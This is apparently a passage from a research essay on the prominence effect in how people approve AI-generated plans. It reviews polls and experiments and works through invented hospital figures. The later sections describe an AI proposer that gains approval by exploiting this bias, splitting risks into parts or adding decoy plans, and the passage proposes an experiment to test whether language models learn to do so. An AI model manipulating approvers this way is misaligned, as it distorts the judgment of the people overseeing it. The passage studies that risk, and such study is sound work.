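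Competition could have the same effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and immediately paid more, but it raised the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. In exploratory analyses of 338 players, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent did, and tended to choose it when they were behind.

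A setback could only happen to a player who won or tied, so a player who was behind had less to lose from choosing Unsafe. She could have chosen it more often without changing how much weight she gave to safety. It is also possible that the players were paying attention to the race and not to the risk.

### Does the public put safety first?

Surveys suggest that most people see safety as the prominent attribute in AI policy. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI is developing too quickly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

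Questions that set safety against speed give similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 69% chose a focus on safety review and 19% chose a focus on AI's opportunities.

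Many people also want their country to lead in AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans consider it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, but the poll didn't make clear how they ranked this against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters chose stricter rules over staying ahead when they had to pick one.

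The majority for safety is smaller in the largest of these studies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in their aim (safety or innovation), in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the result implies that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed.

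The public's preferences may also differ from those of the people who approve plans. Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety among people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, who are probably more likely to be approvers.

None of these results shows a prominence effect. People may simply have a strong preference, and only a second measure, such as matching, can show whether choice exaggerates it. Respondents also weren't told how much slower or safer development would be. Lundgren and Tallberg also collected ratings, which followed the same pattern as the choices. But people rated the proposals on the same screen where they chose between them, and ratings can show a prominence effect too.

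### Accuracy, explanations and waiting times

Other studies measure how people trade off the attributes of AI systems themselves. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, had 261 Americans rate how important it was for an AI's decisions to be explainable. The average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 whether the AI was 60% or 90% accurate. In two later studies, 112 and 1,344 people moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average, they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, although other participants had rated explanations as more important in high-stakes cases.

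These answers are consistent, although they resemble a preference reversal. The rating question didn't ask about the importance of accuracy, so a person could think both attributes matter but accuracy matters more. One end of the slider also represented an AI with no accuracy, which would be of little use however well people understood it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of fewer "mistakes", which may have made it more attractive.

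*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts two other results. In a survey about skin cancer, explainability influenced people's preferences more than accuracy did (27% against 21%). But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose a system for health care, 86% to 92% preferred the more accurate one. The juries, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, had 36 members in total and met for five days each. Outside health care, the jurors valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

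*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies of health AI, lists the survey as a choice experiment. Both results therefore come from choices, made by different people in different countries, so the contrast between them does not indicate a prominence effect. It would have suggested one if the survey had used matching. In the review, effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of 30 settings, and the format in which a system presented its results was often the least important. Effectiveness is therefore a good candidate for the prominent attribute. But these weights come from choices, so they and any prices calculated from them already include any prominence effect.

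*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* asked Australians to choose between screening programs that differed in accuracy, waiting time for results and four other attributes, to work out how much longer they would wait for a better program. Asking another group to state that extra wait directly would make the study a test of the prominence effect.

The prominent attribute may also change with the setting. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Respondents' priorities among accuracy, fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation depended heavily on the decision. Researchers therefore can't assume that one attribute is prominent in all AI plans.

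### Two plans with numbers

Suppose a hospital manager has asked AI agents how to move the hospital's prescriptions to new software. All the figures here are invented.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious prescription errors expected | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Cost | $900,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

1. The manager chooses Plan A. It prevents four more errors for $600,000, so her choice implies that preventing an error is worth at least $150,000.
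2. In a matching task, she says that Plan A would have to cost $700,000 to be exactly as good as Plan B. That is $400,000 for four errors, or $100,000 each. Plan A actually costs more than $700,000, so this answer favours Plan B.
3. An experimenter raises the cost of Plan A in a series of choices, mixed with other questions. She switches to Plan B at $1.1 million. Her choices therefore put the price of preventing an error at $200,000.

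A dollar counts half as much when she chooses as when she matches, so θ is 0.5. Her choice conflicts with her matching answer whenever Plan A costs between $700,000 and $1.1 million.

Suppose instead that the hospital is short of money and cost is the prominent attribute. If θ is again 0.5, each error counts for half as much in her choice, or $50,000. She will choose Plan A only if it costs less than $500,000, although her matching answer favours it up to $700,000. At $600,000, she would choose Plan B and accept four more errors than under Plan A, the plan her matching answer favours.

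### How a proposer could win approval

In the first version, where errors are prominent, a proposer could win approval by preventing more errors at almost any price. Suppose Plan C would reduce errors to four and cost $1.6 million. Compared with Plan A, it prevents four more errors for an extra $700,000, or $175,000 each. That is below the $200,000 per error at which she switches, so she approves it.

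Under Plan C, the hospital spends $1.3 million more than under Plan B and prevents eight more errors. At her matching rate, preventing those errors is worth $800,000, so she has overspent by $500,000. At the rate implied by her choices, it is worth $1.6 million, so Plan C is worth the extra money. Whether the proposer has exploited her or served her well depends on which rate is right.

If developers trained an AI system on approvals, it would learn to produce plans that do very well on the prominent attribute, because people would approve those plans more often. The system wouldn't need to intend this. Where speed is prominent, the same training would favour plans that save time by accepting risks the approver gives little weight.

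A proposer could also change the description instead of the plan. It could divide a risk into parts so that one part is zero, or add a clearly worse plan to make its favourite look better. In an exchange printed in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader first argues for a proposal by citing its effects on the speed of AI development and on public trust. After learning that the other party dislikes both effects, the persuader reveals an effect on safety and stresses that it is much larger.

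The independent critics Drexler proposes could help by listing the attributes a proposer left out and stating how much must be given up to prevent each error. But critics trained on the same approvals as the proposer might learn to favour the same plans. Drexler also suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them protects the approver from plans she can't understand, but it could also favour plans that are best on one obvious attribute, because those are the easiest to explain.

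### An experiment to test the predictions

A test needs people who approve plans at work, such as hospital managers or software leads, and it needs both choice and matching.

1. Several weeks before the main task, participants divide 100 points between the attributes by importance. They also say which attribute would be easier to defend to a board.
2. Half of them then choose between two plans, with the cost of the safer plan varying from person to person. The other half match the plans, some by filling in the cost and others by filling in the number of errors. Some matchers also see the actual value of the missing figure, so that they have the same information as the choosers.
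3. A month later, each participant does the other task, which shows whether individuals contradict themselves.
4. Half the participants read that AI wrote the plans, and half that consultants did. If the source makes no difference to θ, the effect has nothing to do with AI in particular.

About 25 people in each group would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as the average in the 1988 problems. The researchers would need about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 50%.

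For the other three pairs of plans, researchers need versions that vary the conditions in the predictions. They could show or hide the total risk, provide a sample of the work or only describe it, and present the immediate and later benefits together or separately.

Some participants should also read that the board will review patient harm, and others that it will review spending. Among people who consider errors more important than cost, this would separate the effect of an attribute's importance from the effect of how easy it is to justify.

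| What the board will review | If importance matters | If ease of justification matters |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harm | Errors gain weight in choice | Errors gain weight in choice |
| Spending | Errors gain weight in choice | Cost gains weight in choice |

Accountability to the board may make no difference, since Selart found no reliable effect of accountability. But the students in those experiments had no indication of which attribute their audience would care about.

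A second stage could test whether proposers learn to exploit the effect. The experimenters would fix a menu of plans with known costs and error rates, and two copies of a language model would each pick two plans to show each approver. The first copy would earn points when the approver chose the plan it favoured, and the second when the approver's matching answers favoured its plan. After many rounds, the first copy should offer plans that cost more per error prevented than the second copy's plans. If the two copies offer similar plans, approvers' choices are probably not distorting what the model learns, at least with this menu.
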